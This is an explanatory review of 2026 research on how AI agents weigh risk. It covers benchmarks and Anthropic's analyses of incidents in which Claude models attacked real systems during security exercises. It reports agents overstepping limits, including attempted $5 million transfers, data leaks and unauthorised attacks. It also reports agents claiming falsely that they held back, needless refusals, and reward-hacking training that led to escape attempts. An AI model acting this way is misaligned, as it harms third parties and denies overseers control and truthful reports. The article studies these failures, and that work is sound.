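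Both error rates include other kinds of mistakes. An agent can fail a task it should complete because it handles the tools badly, so 19.4% is an upper limit on needless refusals. In the runs where agents should have held back, they took no wrong action but failed to say they were stopping in 17.8%, went ahead in 19.7%, and acted but then claimed to have held back in 2.6%. A wrong action or result therefore occurred in about 22% of these runs, roughly half the headline error rate.

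Agents' success depended more on the kind of problem than on when it appeared. They passed 67% of the pairs with a missing tool but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. Problems that emerged during the work were no harder for them than those visible from the start. In 74% of the failures on problems that emerged during the work, the agent continued after a tool had already returned the evidence it needed to stop.

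The agents also held back no more often when a task involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. They correctly held back on 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. An agent whose penalty grew with the expected harm should usually be more careful with actions that it can't undo. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups contain different tasks and a wrong report can also do harm. Among the more extreme failures, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the payment failed only because the simulated account lacked funds.

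Models that were better at completing tasks were not consistently better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks but held back less reliably. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks, though three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed.

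### The next action at a moment of risk

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at single decisions. It takes 157 records of agents at work, cuts each one where the risk first appears or just before the risky step, and has a model write the next thought and action. All the models therefore face the same decision, whereas in full runs they might reach it by different paths or not at all. The method doesn't measure how mistakes build up over a long task.

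The researchers then create versions of each scenario that change one of six risk factors:

- harm intensity, or how damaging the direct result is, such as a scheduling mistake or leaked passwords
- scale, or how many people or things the action affects
- target susceptibility, or how vulnerable they are
- system dependency, or how much else relies on the thing that the agent changes
- oversight, or whether anyone can check or stop the action before it takes effect
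- reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the damage

A well-calibrated penalty should rise when harm becomes more intense, more widespread or harder to undo. It should also rise when oversight disappears, because then nobody can catch a mistake before it does damage.

Shang and colleagues also write paired versions of scenarios, with and without a safe way to do what the user asked. For example, an agent that has to save power by switching off some household devices can leave the security camera running. In the other version, the user insists on switching off every device, including the camera, so the agent has to warn the user, suggest something else or refuse.

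The evaluation covered 20 models and 1,249 scenarios. The figures below are the shares of unsafe actions. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models, and "open-weight" models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Models | A safe way exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

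Every model acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to finish the task. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, since an agent that ignores risk may still happen to do a task safely when that is possible. The difference between the two groups of models is more informative. Without a safe way to finish, frontier models most often proposed an alternative, while the other general open-weight models more often did what the user asked.

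Frontier models rarely refused a task when there was a safe way to do it. Safety-tuned open-weight models refused such tasks more often than other open-weight models did, which suggests that part of their caution was indiscriminate. Among the leading agents of 2026, needless refusal therefore appears to be less common than unsafe action, at least in tests built around risky decisions. The same models may refuse more or less often in ordinary chat.

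When no safe way to finish existed, changes in oversight produced the highest rate of unsafe actions, about 60% on average across the models compared. Removing the check before execution led to unsafe actions in 45 of the 86 cases where an agent had acted safely in the original scenario. Some agents may have done the same thing in both versions, since an action that is safe because a person must confirm it becomes unsafe when nobody does. Those agents failed to become more careful, but they didn't become bolder. In one case, however, models did change their behaviour, at first withholding customers' personal data but sharing it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable.

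Shang and colleagues graded the models' written reasoning separately from their actions, on a scale from no mention of the risk to an explicit forecast of harm. Models generally acted more safely when they assessed the risk in their reasoning, and when they acted unsafely, it was most often because they overlooked the risk and did as the user asked. But Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after forecasting the harm.

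An agent can recognise a risk and still take it. An agent that overlooks a hazard resembles a robot whose risk estimate is too low, and better information might help it. An agent that describes the harm and goes ahead anyway is more like a robot whose penalty weight is too small. The comparison is loose because a model's written reasoning may not determine its action.

The reasoning grades are also less reliable than the grades for the safety of actions. A panel of language models agreed with human graders on 68% of the reasoning grades and 79% of the safety grades. The sample deliberately included cases that split the panel, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary cases. Even so, small differences between models with unsafe action rates of 5% to 7% mean little.

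### Refusals that don't carry over to tools

Developers often test safety by checking whether a model refuses harmful requests in conversation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same model would refuse when it could act on the request. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three. Each set presents the same request as ordinary chat, as a task with tools, and as a task with tools and pressure to comply. Simple programs check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or bypassing an approval.

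| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on harmful requests | Unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, without the added pressure, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289. Its high refusal rate in chat was therefore weak evidence that it would act safely.

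Command-R-7B appears safest mostly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it used a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Its low rate of unsafe actions therefore doesn't mean it was good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Safety reminders in the standing instructions helped some models much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B.

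Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that differs between harmful and harmless requests and that earlier research had linked to refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, unsafe tool calls were more likely when it was weaker. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. Strengthening it enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls also made the models stop using tools for harmless tasks or produce poor text. This looks more like a general increase in caution than better judgement about hazards.

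The three versions of a request differ in wording as well as in the tools available, because the tool versions name particular tools. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap. The percentages also may not apply to the frontier models of 2026, which are much more capable than the five models tested.

### An explicit option to quit

Agents may go ahead with risky actions partly because their instructions don't mention that they can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools for systems such as banking, medical records and door locks. Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, one explicitly allowed the model to quit at any time, and one required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act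 safely.

Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by an average of 0.17 and hardly changed helpfulness. The explicit rules raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

| Model | Safety, no quit option → explicit rules | Helpfulness, no quit option → explicit rules | Tasks quit under explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
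| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but the change differed between models. The six proprietary models, which produced most of the gain in safety, lost about 0.10 in helpfulness on average. The open-weight models seldom quit, and small gains in their helpfulness scores partly offset that loss in the overall average.

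The study also can't show how often the models would quit needlessly, because stopping was often the right choice. Every task had vague or incomplete instructions, and the simulator was designed to create conditions in which agents were likely to fail. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that Claude 4 Sonnet may have lost so little helpfulness because it would have done badly on the tasks it quit. On clear and harmless tasks, the same rules might cause many more unnecessary stops, since an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence.

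### Recklessness in real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' task was to retrieve hidden data from a practice target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

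Anthropic calls one of the problems it found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. It calls the other biased reasoning, because the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems they reached were real. The models kept to the goal they had been given and did not try to hide their actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to attack anything.

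In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In Anthropic's own simulation of one of the earlier incidents, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be quite different.

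Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent acted harmfully because its learned penalty was too small, because it had a wrong belief about the situation or because a competing reward outweighed the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot enters the busy yard, where the true risk is 5%. With a correct estimate and the usual weight of 50, it would value the trip at 0.95 − 2.50 = −1.55 and stay out. Any one of three changes would send it in:

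- A penalty weight of 10 makes the trip worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.
- A risk estimate of 1% makes it worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49.
- A reward of 3 for each clean trip makes it worth 2.85 − 2.50 = 0.35.

An investigator has to change one thing at a time and see whether the robot still enters to tell these causes apart. Anthropic did something similar with its models by going back to particular points in a run, changing what the model had seen or read, and letting it continue.

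In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the real internet was a simulation, because the models kept describing it as one. It has since withdrawn that claim. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that they might be from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from taking that route, so its beliefs had some influence on its actions. Mythos 5 also stopped 90% of the time when reminded of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when reminded three turns earlier.

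In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. A wrong belief about permission therefore seems to explain more of this case than a lack of caution does, although a more careful agent would have checked that it had permission.

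A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, lost access to its practice target partway through the exercise and then attacked unrelated systems. When investigators gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing the target. When they replayed the run from a later point, after doubts about whether the internet was real had appeared in its reasoning, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. This suggests that pressure to finish contributed to the attack, and that an exit is most effective before the agent has found another way to continue. It also has to work. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to leave its exercise eight times and couldn't, then attacked a real system.

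There is also some direct evidence that training rewards can produce such behaviour. *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed it to earn reward by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to escape from its test environment and attack other systems, though it had done nothing comparably dangerous before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding success by any means can make a model reckless, but not that such rewards caused the four incidents. Anthropic doesn't claim they were the only cause, and its September analysis found no single origin for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.
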